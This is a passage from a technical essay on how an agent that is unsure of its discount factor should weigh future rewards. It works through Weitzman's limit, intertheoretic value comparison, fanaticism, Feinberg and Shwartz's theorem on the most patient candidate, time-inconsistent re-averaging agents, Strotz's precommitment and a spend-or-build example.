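On the fourth scale the agent divides each score by γ¹⁰, the weight on a reward ten steps away. This multiplies the impatient candidate's scores by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the patient candidate's by only 1.106, so the agent builds only if its credence in the patient candidate exceeds 512/565.6, or about 90.5 percent. The choice of step 10 is arbitrary. If the scale instead makes a reward at step 20 count equally for both candidates, the threshold rises to about 99.99 percent.

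The first scale corresponds to Weitzman's method, which measures value in present rewards, and the last to Gollier's, which measures it in future rewards. Changing the scale has the same effect as changing the credences. Moving from the first scale to the fourth is equivalent to multiplying the odds on the impatient candidate by 926.

Weitzman's limit holds under any such change as long as the scale stays fixed. With even credences, the patient candidate contributes more than half of the averaged weight on every reward after step 0 on the first scale, from step 6 onward on the second, and after step 10 on the fourth. The choice of fixed scale therefore affects one-off and early choices, but an agent that keeps making choices for long enough ends up following the patient candidate on any of them. To get Gollier's rising rate, the agent would have to change its unit with the date of the reward,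 valuing a reward at step 100 in step-100 units and a reward at step 200 in step-200 units.

### Comparing value across moral theories

Philosophers face the same difficulty in deciding how to act under uncertainty between moral theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* illustrates it with two theories about population. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by the average. If the two theories place equal value on changes in a world with one inhabitant, the stakes in a world of billions are far higher under the total view, so it decides almost every choice there even at low credence. If they place equal value on changes in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view decides almost everything. Several philosophers conclude that comparisons of value between moral theories are never,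 or almost never, possible.

MacAskill and colleagues think they often are. In their view, the strength of a moral reason is an absolute quantity, as mass is, so two theories that rank options identically but assign them different stakes are different theories. To compare two theories, people should then work out which versions of them deserve the most credence, using intuitions about cases and general arguments, as they do for other moral questions.

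Their example is Sophie, who gives extra weight to the people close to her and then comes to suspect that everyone counts equally. She could raise the weight she gives strangers to match her family's, or lower her family's to match that of strangers. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that the right version depends on what changed her mind. She should raise the strangers' weight if she was struck by how arbitrary it is who happens to be close to her, and lower her family's if she was attracted by the simplicity of the impartial theory.

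An agent that starts from γ = 0.5 and comes to suspect γ = 0.99 is in a similar position. Perhaps it suspects this because it thinks that delay alone cannot make a reward matter less. It should then raise later rewards toward the value of present ones, which gives the first scale and a threshold of 1 percent. Lowering present rewards to the level of distant ones gives something like the fourth scale. But the agent would then have to pick a step to serve as the stranger, and there is no obvious choice because at γ = 0.5 each step counts half as much as the one before. This is some reason to prefer the first scale, though not a decisive one.

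Dividing credence between scales does not settle the matter either, because the result depends on which candidate's unit is held fixed. Suppose the agent thinks the first and fourth scales equally likely. If it holds the impatient candidate's unit fixed, the patient candidate's advantage is either 48.5 or 0.05, which averages 24.3 and gives a threshold of 2 percent. If it holds the patient candidate's unit fixed, the impatient candidate's advantage is either 0.5 or 463, which averages 232 and gives a threshold of 83 percent. This is the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle again, since averaging a ratio and averaging its inverse give different answers. The absolute scale that MacAskill and colleagues propose would remove the ambiguity, but only for an agent that knew where its candidates lay on it.

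### Giving each candidate an equal say

Another approach looks for a fair comparison between theories rather than the true one. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends a principle of equal say, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. The paper tentatively recommends variance normalization, which rescales the theories so that their scores all have the same variance across the options. An older proposal, by Ted Lockhart, instead equalizes the difference between each theory's scores for its best and worst options.

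When there are only two options, both methods equalize the gap between them, which gives the third row of the table. The agent then ignores the stakes, and irrelevant options can change its choice. Suppose there is a third option, "do nothing", which yields 0 forever. The range from best to worst becomes 2 under γ = 0.5 and 148.5 under γ = 0.99. Under Lockhart's rule, the advantage of spending becomes 0.5/2 = 0.25 and the advantage of building becomes 48.5/148.5 = 0.327, so the credence in γ = 0.99 above which the agent builds falls from 50 to 43 percent. An agent with a credence of 45 percent would spend if it had only the first two options, but build if it could also do nothing.

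The paper's answer is to normalize across every decision the agent might face, weighting each by how likely the agent initially thought it was. This lets some decisions have higher stakes than others, and it avoids cycles in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But the result depends on which decisions the agent thinks it might face. If the reward at each step can be anything between 0 and some maximum, the difference in value between the best and worst streams is proportional to 1/(1−γ), so Lockhart's rule gives the second row of the table and a threshold of 34 percent. Variance normalization gives the same threshold if each option pays a constant reward forever. If rewards instead vary independently from step to step, the standard deviation of the discounted total is proportional to 1/√(1−γ²), and the threshold is 6 percent.

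The paper also sets out an objection to the whole approach, which is that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If much more really is at stake when the agent is patient, giving theories an equal say hides this, and those large stakes are what give the patient candidate its power in Weitzman's argument. The paper's contributors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on this line of work, reports that the group found no clearly best method, and that any method that respects unanimous preferences and is unaffected by irrelevant options must let one theory dictate every choice.

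### A candidate that does not discount

The scale matters most when one candidate is γ = 1, which gives a reward the same weight however distant it is. Over the first n steps of the spend-or-build game, spending brings in n and building brings in 1.5(n−1), so building leads by 0.5n − 1.5, which grows without limit. On the first scale, spending can gain at most 0.5 under γ = 0.5, so any positive credence in γ = 1 is eventually enough to make the agent build. At a credence of one in a million, this takes about a million steps.

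The same reasoning would make the agent accept any finite loss now for a permanent gain, however small. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*: a theory with tiny credence determines the decision because its stakes are enormous. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 percent sure of utilitarianism, under which he should lie, and has 1 percent credence in a theory under which lying is infinitely wrong. If he decides by averaging over the two theories, he will let the ten people die.

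One reply, which the philosopher Jacob Ross considered, is to accept the conclusion. MacAskill and colleagues answer that infinite stakes break the method, which is worse than producing odd advice. Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, and the average is then undefined. An agent with γ = 1 has a similar problem. It can compare spending with building by their running totals, but if one stream of rewards is 1, 0, 1, 0, … and another is 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the difference between the totals alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

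Ross's other reply is to give such theories no credence, or an infinitely small one. MacAskill and colleagues object that a credence of zero means no evidence could change one's mind. It would also be hard to justify here, since some people report having no time preference.

An agent could also cap the value of any outcome. MacAskill and colleagues point out that choices then depend oddly on how much value the past contains, and become bizarre near the cap. A hazard rate is a less drastic limit. An agent with a known 0.1 percent chance of ceasing to exist at each step weighs later rewards as if γ were 0.999, even if it cares about every step equally. The advantage of building is then 498.5, and the threshold on the first scale is 0.1 percent, which is small but not zero. This limit fails if the agent gives any credence to a hazard rate of zero.

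Rescaling by 1−γ also removes the infinity. As γ approaches 1, the advantage of building, measured on that scale, approaches 0.5, and the threshold approaches 33 percent. Under this version of the undiscounted candidate, however, the agent cares only about its average reward over all time, so it is indifferent between building now and building after a million steps.

MacAskill and colleagues offer Doug a way out that uses his uncertainty about the scale. He could give some credence to the idea that the two theories agree on the wrongness of a lie, instead of assuming that they agree on the value of a life. If they agree on the lie, MacAskill and colleagues' figures make the case for telling it under utilitarianism 99 times as strong as the case against it under the rival theory. Doug should therefore tell the lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least a ninety-ninth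 of his credence in the rival theory.

An agent with an undiscounted candidate can do the same. It holds that candidate's unit fixed and divides its credence in γ = 0.5 between the first scale and the second. On the second scale the advantage of spending is also infinite, but half as large as the advantage of building, so the agent spends if its credence in γ = 0.5 on that scale is more than twice its credence in γ = 1. If it holds the impatient candidate's unit fixed instead, the infinity returns and it builds at any credence.

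MacAskill and colleagues' main defence is that the same difficulty arises under ordinary uncertainty. Someone who gives any credence to an infinitely good heaven, open only to churchgoers, faces it even if they have no doubts about morality. MacAskill and colleagues expect one solution to work for both problems, but concede that nobody has yet found a wholly satisfactory one.

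## Feinberg and Shwartz's theorem: the most patient candidate decides after a finite time

For an agent that chooses only once, whether to spend or build can depend on the scale, even at the same credence. Most agents choose many times, and each choice affects their later options. Weitzman's limit gives the weight on a reward at a distant date, but it does not settle what such an agent should do at step 6 or step 60. Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz proved in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) that if the MDP is finite, then after some finite step the best policy takes only actions that are optimal under the most patient candidate discount rate.

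### A sum of discounted totals

Feinberg and Shwartz study an agent that adds up several discounted totals, each with its own discount factor and its own rewards. If action a in state x brings reward rⱼ(x, a) under the factor γⱼ, the agent maximizes the expected value of

Σₙ Σⱼ γⱼⁿ rⱼ(xₙ, aₙ), where 1 > γ₁ > γ₂ > …

They had in mind investments, production and projects of different durations. An agent that averages over candidate discount factors is a special case, where rⱼ is the ordinary reward multiplied by the agent's credence in γⱼ and by the factor the common scale assigns to γⱼ.

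The theorem covers a committed agent, which picks its whole policy at step 0 and keeps to it, in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. From some finite step N₁ on, every optimal policy takes only actions that are optimal under γ₁ alone. Credences and scale affect how large N₁ is, but the theorem holds for any positive credence in γ₁.

Before N₁ the best action in a given state can change from one step to the next, so the agent has to keep track of time, which an agent with a single known discount factor never needs to do. Feinberg and Shwartz prove that with several discount factors, a fixed rule, which treats the same state the same way at every step, can fall short of the best policy even if it randomizes.

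The same sum can describe an agent unsure how long it will live, but Shwartz (2001), in *Death and discounting*, warns against reading the sum as a model of several time scales. In general, it models a process with partial information, such as one where the agent doesn't know the hazard rate.

### The smallest mistake against the shrinking stakes

The formula for N₁ compares two amounts. Carmon (2007) gives it as follows in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, a student report that Shwartz supervised.

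Suppose the agent takes one action that is not optimal under γ₁ and acts optimally for γ₁ ever after. It loses some positive amount of value, discounted at γ₁. The smallest such loss, over all states and all suboptimal actions, is ε₁. Because there are finitely many states and actions, ε₁ is greater than zero.

For every other candidate γⱼ, let Dⱼ be the gap in value between the best and the worst policy, starting from whichever state makes the gap widest. This is the most that could ever be at stake under γⱼ. Then N₁ is the first step n at which

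ε₁ > Σⱼ (γⱼ/γ₁)ⁿ Dⱼ, summing over all the candidates except γ₁

Each ratio γⱼ/γ₁ is below 1, so the right-hand side shrinks toward zero and eventually drops below ε₁.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy makes a mistake under γ₁ at some step n, at or after N₁. Discounted to step 0, the mistake loses at least γ₁ⁿε₁ under γ₁, and the gain under the other candidates is at most the sum of γⱼⁿDⱼ. Dividing both amounts by γ₁ⁿ gives the two sides of the inequality, so the gain is smaller than the loss. Switching at step n to the policy that is best for γ₁ would therefore have been better, which contradicts the assumption that the original policy was optimal. Carmon and Shwartz (2008) give the full argument in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*. The ratio (γⱼ/γ₁)ⁿ also made Weitzman's higher interest rates drop out of the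 average.

### Spend-or-build with 1 percent credence in patience

Suppose the agent in the spend-or-build game gives 1 percent credence to γ = 0.99 and 99 percent to γ = 0.5, and measures value in present rewards. If it had to choose once and for all between building now and spending forever, it would spend, though only just: spending forever scores 2.98 and building at once 2.97. But it can also spend for a while and build later. A plan that builds at step n scores

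2.98 + 0.485 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.495 × 0.5ⁿ

| Build at step | Share of the averaged weight due to γ = 0.99 | Averaged discount factor to the next step | Score of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.505 | 2.970 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.519 | 3.332 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.566 | 3.415 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.615 | 3.426 |
| 6 | 38% | 0.685 | 3.429 |
| 7 | 55% | 0.768 | 3.428 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.943 | 3.418 |
| Never | – | – | 2.980 |

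The best committed plan spends at steps 0 to 5, builds at step 6, and scores 15 percent more than spending forever. The best fixed rule builds with a probability of about 6.5 percent at every step and scores 3.344, which is less than the committed plan.

The third column shows why the agent builds when it does. If it delays building by one step, it gains a reward of 1 at that step and loses 1.5 at the next. Waiting is therefore better as long as the averaged weight falls by more than a third between the two steps, which means the averaged factor is below 2/3. An agent with a single discount factor is indifferent between spending and building at the same threshold, γ = 2/3. Seen from step 0, the averaged factor is 0.615 at step 5, below the threshold, and 0.685 at step 6, above it.

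Carmon's formula puts N₁ at step 7. Under γ = 0.99, the smallest mistake is to spend once more before building, which loses 0.485, or 0.00485 after weighting by credence. Under γ = 0.5, the gap between spending forever and building at once is 0.5, or 0.495 after weighting. Relative to values under the patient candidate, this weighted gap shrinks to 0.0082 by step 6 and 0.0041 by step 7, which is below 0.00485. The formula is one step late because it counts the whole gap of 0.5, although one step of delay gains only 0.25. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper formula that uses the gain from the single deviation. That gain is 51 times the loss at step 0, and the ratio falls by a factor of 1.98 per step, dropping below 1 at step 6.

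The step at which the agent builds depends only weakly on its credence:

| Credence in γ = 0.99 | Best step to build | N₁ | Gain over spending forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 47% |
| 10% | 3 | 4 | 39% |
| 1% | 6 | 7 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 11 | 2% |
| One in a million | 20 | 21 | 0.002% |

The agent builds at once if its credence in γ = 0.99 is above 34 percent, and each tenfold cut in that credence postpones building by three or four steps. If the agent could not wait, the threshold for building would be 1 percent. The timing also depends on the scale used to measure value. If the agent measures value in step-10 rewards instead of present ones, it builds exactly ten steps later.

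### How long the wait can be

Bahmani and colleagues study an agent that acts for several people with different discount factors, which leads to the same algebra. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it for $1 million each, after which each earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice would expand now and Bob would never expand. The combined value is $13.0 million if they expand now, $13.5 million if they never expand, and $14.1 million if they wait two years and then expand.

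Bahmani and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find the best time-dependent plan efficiently unless two discount factors are very close together. The algorithm solves the MDP for the most patient person, breaks ties by turning to the next most patient, and then works backwards from the date at which deviations stop improving the result. Finding the best fixed rule, which is simpler but gives a worse result, is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for it.

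When two discount factors are close, the weight on the less patient person's preference takes a long time to fade. Bahmani and colleagues construct a family of cases in which two people receive different rewards. With factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the more patient person's preference prevails only after about 760 steps. With factors of about 0.50251 and 0.50249, it takes about 120,000 steps.

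The agent also waits longer when spending and building are worth nearly the same under the patient candidate. Suppose the two candidates in the spend-or-build game are 0.667 and 0.5, with equal credence. Because 0.667 is only just above the threshold of 2/3, delaying by one step loses almost no value under that candidate, and the agent spends for 22 steps before it builds. With 0.99 in place of 0.667, it would build at once.

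At exactly 2/3 the patient candidate is indifferent at every step, so both actions are optimal under γ₁ and the theorem does not restrict the agent. The choice then depends on γ = 0.5, and the agent spends at every step. In general, the agent drops the actions that are suboptimal under γ₁, then does the same for γ₂ among the remaining actions, and so on. Carmon and Shwartz show that if all the candidates share one reward function, this process ends after at most 2S − 1 rounds, where S is the number of states. Any policies still tied have the same value under every discount factor.

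Carmon points out that changing γ₁ slightly to avoid ties does not remove the difficulty. As the change gets smaller, the smallest mistake becomes tiny and N₁ grows toward infinity.

### Cases with no finite N₁

If the agent has infinitely many states or actions, the losses from its mistakes can be arbitrarily small, so ε₁ can be zero. Suppose that at every step the agent can give up x²/2 in reward to gain x at the next step, with x anywhere between 0 and 1. Under a known discount factor γ, the best x is γ itself. Under 1 percent credence in 0.99 and 99 percent in 0.5, the best x is the averaged discount factor for that step: 0.505 at step 0, 0.943 at step 10 and 0.9899 at step 20. It never reaches 0.99, so no N₁ exists. But the theorem's conclusion still nearly holds in this example, since after a few dozen steps the agent's choices are practically indistinguishable from those of an agent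 that was sure of 0.99.

The failure is more serious if the most patient candidate cares about the average reward over all time instead of a discounted total. Krass, Filar and Sinha showed in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* that an optimal policy may not exist in this case. In the spend-or-build game, delay does not change the long-run average as long as the agent eventually builds, and each extra step of delay brings a small gain under γ = 0.5. Building at step 11 is therefore better than building at step 10, step 12 is better than step 11, and so on, but never building is worse than building at any step. The agent can get as close as it likes to the upper limit on its score, but no plan reaches it. In their handbook chapter *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz recommend replacing the average with a discount factor close to 1, since optimal policies then exist in finite models.

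A candidate's discount factor can also vary over time. For example, an agent might think that it discounts steeply at first and gently later, but be unsure how steeply. When discount factors vary, the candidate with the slowest decline may never come to determine the agent's choices. Carmon hypothesized that it eventually would, then found a counterexample.

The agent is in a lower state and can stay there or move up for good. Its first objective has weights (0.75ⁿ + 0.25ⁿ)/2 and its second has weights 0.25ⁿ, so the first always declines more slowly. Under the first objective, staying gives a reward of 6 a step, moving gives 0 once, and being up gives 8 a step. These rewards make staying and moving exactly equal in the 0.75 part, so the 0.25 part breaks the tie in favour of staying. Under the second objective, being up gives 100 a step and everything else gives 0. The first objective's preference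 for staying therefore fades just as fast as the much larger gain from moving, and never overtakes it. The agent should move up, even though the slower-declining objective on its own favours staying at every step.

This is a smaller problem for an agent with one reward function, because the agent can break every candidate down into its constant discount factors and apply the theorem to the longer list. Carmon's example depends on the two objectives rewarding different things, which uncertainty about patience alone does not produce.

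Carmon and Shwartz extend the theorem to infinitely many candidates, as long as there is a largest candidate, it is below 1, and the credence-weighted sum is well behaved. For example, if an agent gives 58 percent credence to γ = 0.99, 29 percent to 0.99², 10 percent to 0.99³, and so on, its optimal policy is a fixed rule from some step onward. The result does not cover a list such as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …, which has no largest member.

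The theorem also does not cover hyperbolic discounting, because there is no most patient candidate γ₁. The weights 1/(1 + kt) come from a continuous spread of credence over discount rates that extends down to zero, as in the model that Fedus and colleagues use for hazard rates. However patient a candidate is, some credence goes to more patient ones. Carmon and Shwartz prove that every discount function their theorem covers must behave in the long run like a constant times γⁿ, which a hyperbolic function never does. The hyperbolic weights also add up to infinity, so even spending forever has infinite value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* keeps the hyperbolic function by imposing conditions on the environment.

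The hyperbolic agent's averaged discount factor from one step to the next is (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + 1)). This rises toward 1, so the agent still ends up more patient than one whose most patient candidate is 0.99. If it compares plans in the spend-or-build game by their running totals, it builds by step 2 at the latest, whatever the value of k. However, its policy is not guaranteed to settle down in every finite MDP.

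*Markov decision processes with exponentially representable discounting* (2009), the journal version of Carmon and Shwartz's work, states that outside their class such settled policies in general do not exist. Their counterexample uses discount weights that fall by more than half at each step, except that the weight at every sixth step is doubled. The agent repeatedly chooses between a two-step loop that gives a reward of 3 at the start and a four-step loop that gives a reward of 4. Its best policy alternates between the loops forever, so that it is back at the start for each doubled step. Averaging over constant discount factors cannot produce these weights, because the resulting discount rate never rises over time. The counterexample therefore shows that the general theorem does not hold for all discount weights, but not that it fails for an agent unsure of its own patience.

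### What the agent can do before and after N₁

The theorem covers only exactly optimal policies, but a policy can be nearly optimal while ignoring the distant future. Carmon constructs one by planning optimally up to a step so late that the discounted rewards after it add up to almost nothing, then acting arbitrarily. Such a step always exists if rewards are bounded and every discount factor is below 1. An agent that tolerates a small shortfall therefore need not follow the most patient candidate at any date.

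How much this matters depends on the stakes as well as the credence. With one chance in a million of γ = 0.99, the best plan is to build at step 20, but its score of about 2 is only 0.00004 higher than the score from spending forever. An agent that made small planning errors, or had to use resources to plan, might reasonably never build. If the unlikely candidate were γ = 0.999999 instead, building would add about 0.5 to a score of about 3.

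The theorem's other weakness is that it constrains the agent only in the states it reaches, and the agent's choices before N₁ help determine which states those are. Suppose the spend-or-build game has a third action, selling out, which gives a reward of 4 immediately and nothing afterwards. Under γ = 0.99, selling out is worth 4 and building is worth 148.5. But if the agent has 1 percent credence in γ = 0.99, selling out at step 0 has an average score of 4 and the best plan without selling out scores 3.43, so the agent sells out. It then has no choices left, so everything it does afterwards is trivially optimal for the patient candidate, and the theorem holds.

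A credence of about 1.4 percent would have been enough to stop the sale. An offer of 10 instead of 4 would raise the required credence to between 5 and 6 percent. Agents that can sell, spend or sign away what they have may do so long before N₁.

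## The agent that recalculates at every step and may never build

Feinberg and Shwartz's agent commits to a whole policy at step 0, but people and programs can usually reconsider. A *re-averaging agent* averages over its candidate discount factors again at every step, using the same credences, and takes the action that then looks best. In the spend-or-build game, a committed agent with 1 percent credence in γ = 0.99 and 99 percent in γ = 0.5 spends for six steps and then builds. A re-averaging agent with the same credences makes the same plan at step 0, but it makes that plan again at every later step, so it keeps spending and never builds.

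### Why only a constant rate keeps its plans

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a person who chooses the best plan of consumption for the years ahead and can reconsider it later. Even if everything turns out as expected, the person will generally abandon the plan, because they discount consumption by how far away it is. For example, someone may look forward to champagne next September 26 because it is their birthday, and that reason stays the same as the date approaches, but if they also care less about the champagne because it is months away, this discount shrinks every day.

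Let λ(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away. At step 0, the agent gives a reward at step 11 λ(11)/λ(10) times the weight of a reward at step 10. At step 10, the later reward is one step away and the earlier one is immediate, so the ratio is λ(1)/λ(0). The agent's ranking of the two rewards is guaranteed to stay the same only if these ratios are equal. Requiring this for every pair of dates forces λ(n) = γⁿ for a constant γ, which Strotz calls the harmony case.

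An average of several constant rates is not constant. Weitzman proved that the averaged rate falls with distance whenever the candidates differ, so an agent that averages afresh at each step is exposed to Strotz's problem. Take equal credences in γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, and a choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1.2 one step later:

| Steps until the smaller reward | Value of the 1 | Value of the 1.2 | Preferred |
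|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.453 | 0.537 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.657 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.738 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.894 | 1 |

Ten steps away, the agent plans to wait for the 1.2, but one step before the smaller reward arrives, it switches to taking the 1. An agent sure of its discount rate wouldn't switch, since it would always take the 1 at γ = 0.5 and always wait at γ = 0.99. The patient candidate dominates the average ten steps out, but when the 1 is available immediately, the impatient candidate again has half of the weight.

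A cleverer way of adding up the scores would not help. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers an agent that combines several objectives, each with its own discount factor. Suppose the combined preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility, are indifferent between two prospects whenever the prospects score equally on every objective, and do not change merely because time passes. Given some technical conditions, the combined discount factor must then equal every objective's discount factor, which is impossible if they differ. The theorem allows the objectives to have different rewards, but the reversal in the table arises even though the two candidates have the same rewards.

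### Always six steps away

At step 0, the 1 percent agent expects 3.43 from building at step 6, 2.98 from spending forever and 2.97 from building at once, so it spends. At step 1 it has the same credences and faces the same game, so the best date for building is now step 7. It keeps postponing and ends up spending forever, which leaves it 13 percent worse off by its step 0 estimate. The loss can be larger at higher credences. With 10 percent credence in γ = 0.99, the agent plans at every step to build three steps later, and collects 11.8 instead of the 16.4 it expected.

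Pitis has a similar example in which an agent chooses between work and play. Play pays 0.5 a step with a discount factor of 0.5, and work pays 0.3 a step with a factor of 0.9. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, working forever 3.00, and playing forever only 1.00. The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow, but it makes the same decision every day and so plays forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

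In an example from *Time Consistent Discounting*, an agent cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. It can collect a prize at any time, and the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. Waiting one more step always looks better, so the agent never collects the prize.

All of these agents wrongly expect to follow their own plans. In the 1 percent case, an agent that foresaw its later choices would do no better. Building at once scores 2.97, which is lower than the score for building at any later step or for never building, so spending now is better than building now whatever the agent believes about its later choices. If it correctly predicts that it will never build, it still spends, because never building scores 2.98.

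Foresight does help at higher credences:

| Credence in γ = 0.99 | Committed agent builds at | Re-averaging agent that trusts its plans | Re-averaging agent that foresees its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | step 0 | builds at step 0 | builds at step 0 |
| 10% | step 3 | never builds | builds at some step from 0 to 9 |
| 2% | step 5 | never builds | builds at some step from 0 to 69 |
| 1% | step 6 | never builds | never builds |

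With 10 percent credence, the foreseeing agent would rather build now than never, but it would rather have a later self build than build now, as long as that self acts within nine steps. If it expects to build at step 3, it spends until then. At step 3 it builds, because if it waited, it would not be willing to build again until step 13, which is too long to wait. Expecting to build at step 8 would be just as self-fulfilling. Its credences and the rules of the game don't determine which of ten possible dates it builds on.

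Lattimore and Hutter found the same ambiguity when they treated an agent's selves at different times as players in a game. They prove that, under mild conditions on the rewards, there is always a policy that no single self would want to depart from, but there may be several such policies with different payoffs. In their growing-prize example there are two, one that collects 1/2 at once and one that collects 2/3 a step later. They see this as another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

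Strotz gave a more definite answer to a different problem, how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over a lifetime. On his solution, a person who cannot bind their later selves should behave as if they discounted at one constant rate, the rate at which their discount function is falling at the present moment. For someone who is equally unsure whether they discount at 1 or 7 percent a year, that rate is 4 percent. The whole effect of averaging was to make their discount rate decline toward 1 percent, and that decline then has no influence on what they do.

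Strotz's rule does not carry over to every problem, and he remarked that a version with separate periods looked more complex. In the spend-or-build game with 10 percent credence, the averaged factor for the next step is 0.549. An agent that always used this factor would never build, whereas the foreseeing agent builds within ten steps. In both problems, though, the agent acts less patiently than its long-range plans call for.

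### Why survival keeps an agent on schedule

Suppose instead that the agent cares equally about every step it lives through, but doesn't know its chance of surviving each step. It gives 1 percent credence to a survival chance of 0.99 and 99 percent to 0.5. At step 0 its averaged weights match those of the agent that is unsure how much it cares, so it makes the same plan. Each step it survives multiplies the odds on 0.99 by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. Its credence in 0.99 rises from 1 percent to 24 percent at step 5 and 38 percent at step 6. Building at once is the best plan whenever this credence is above 34 percent, so the agent builds at step 6, as planned.

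Peter Sozou described such an agent in 1998, with a constant but unknown hazard rate, and Omar Azfar extended the model in 1999 to agents that also discount at a constant rate. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves the general result. Let S(t) be the chance of surviving to date t. An agent alive at date t that revises its credences by the rules of probability gives itself a chance S(s)/S(t) of reaching a later date s. Revising therefore divides the weights on all later dates by the same number, S(t), which does not change any ranking. Whatever the pattern of hazards, the agent keeps its plans if and only if its remaining discounting, the part that reflects how much it cares about the future, is at a constant rate.

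Halevy reports Azfar's observation that Weitzman's set-up, with a constant but unknown discount rate, leads to inconsistent choices. The two cases start from the same averages and diverge only because one agent learns something from being alive and the other does not.

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, argue that Sozou's model therefore cannot explain familiar reversals. In their example, a person decides in February to do a seven-hour tax return on April 1 instead of an eight-hour one on April 15, then changes their mind as April 1 approaches. They say that in Sozou's model the person should become more resolved, because the task has not gone away and the estimated hazard rate has dropped. Halevy's proof implies instead that the person's resolve should not change, because the chance of reaching April 15 given that one reaches April 1 is the same whether calculated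 in February or in March. The drop in the estimated hazard rate does make the agent more patient about new choices, such as one between today and two weeks from today.

Dasgupta and Maskin also separate two meanings of hyperbolic discounting: being more patient when choosing between two distant dates than between two similar near ones, and changing one's mind about the same two dates as they approach. An agent with an unknown hazard rate shows only the first, while an agent that is unsure how much it cares about the future, and re-averages at each step, shows both.

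An agent can sensibly change its mind when it learns something new. In Dasgupta and Maskin's explanation, a blackbird waits for one of two fruit bushes to ripen, and either might ripen early. It may reasonably start by watching the bush with the richer but later fruit, then switch once it learns that this fruit has not ripened early. The re-averaging agent learns nothing between step 0 and step 6, so its change of mind can't be defended this way.

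### What could take the place of survival

The 1 percent agent will build on schedule only if something shifts its weights by a factor of 1.98 per step. Reflection might do this. If the agent really has a discount factor and can find out what it is, its uncertainty will eventually end, and it will stop averaging and procrastinating.

But reflection works differently from survival, because an agent in doubt about how much it cares about the future is still there in every case. An agent's present credence should equal the average of the credences it expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. This rule holds for survival, since the credence rises to 38 percent only in the 2.5 percent of cases in which the agent is still alive at step 6. If the agent instead learns the truth by reflecting, in 1 case out of 100 it finds that it is patient, and in the other 99 it spends forever and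 has no reason to regret it.

Learning its true discount rate at step 0 gives the agent an averaged score of 3.465, compared with 3.429 for the best committed plan, because it can then choose to build only if it is patient. But the pull toward patience is much weaker than in Feinberg and Shwartz's theorem. An agent with 1 percent credence that it is patient has a 1 percent chance of ending up acting patiently, whereas in the theorem it is certain to do so.

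A re-averaging agent would have spent whichever candidate discount rate is true, so its record of spending is no evidence for either. A person who notices that they have spent every pay cheque for ten years, by contrast, might conclude that they are impatient.

The remaining possibility is that the agent changes its weights without any evidence. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent keeps its plans in every environment if and only if its weights on future dates at each step are its original weights multiplied by some constant. Any discount function passes this test if the agent keeps measuring time from its first step instead of restarting the function at each step. For example, an agent that cares only about what happens up to step 100 passes, but one that always cares only about the next 100 steps fails.

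The averaging agent could therefore keep a running weight for each candidate, starting at its credence in that candidate and multiplying by the candidate's γ at each step. By step 6, the ratio of the patient weight to the impatient one has grown sixtyfold, from 1:99 to about 60:99, which gives the patient candidate 38 percent of the total weight. The arithmetic is the same as for survival. Pitis's solution is similar, since it lets rewards depend on the agent's past choices and needs only one additional parameter for each objective.

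Both agents put the candidate discount rates on a common scale, but they set that scale at different times. The committed agent fixes it at step 0, so a reward at step 0 counts equally under both candidates and a reward at step 6 counts sixty times as much under the patient one. The re-averaging agent resets the scale at every step so that a reward at the current step counts equally under both. Each reset removes the extra weight that the patient candidate has gained.

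This also shows why the running weights are awkward. At step 20, an agent that keeps them will put 99.99 percent of the weight on a candidate to which it still gives 1 percent credence. It would have to justify this by its choice of first step, and it may be hard to say which step that was. If it had started counting six steps earlier, it should be building today. It also can't justify the weights by the consistency of its choices alone, because an agent that re-averaged once, at step 50, and counted from there would be just as consistent afterwards.

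### Binding oneself

Strotz describes two ways to cope with such a conflict. In *consistent planning*, the person chooses the best plan that they will actually follow, as the foreseeing agent does. In *precommitment*, the person restricts their later choices or attaches penalties to them. Strotz opens his paper with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, and also gives everyday examples, such as Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest. He had his own nine-month salary paid over twelve months, although he could have used the interest.

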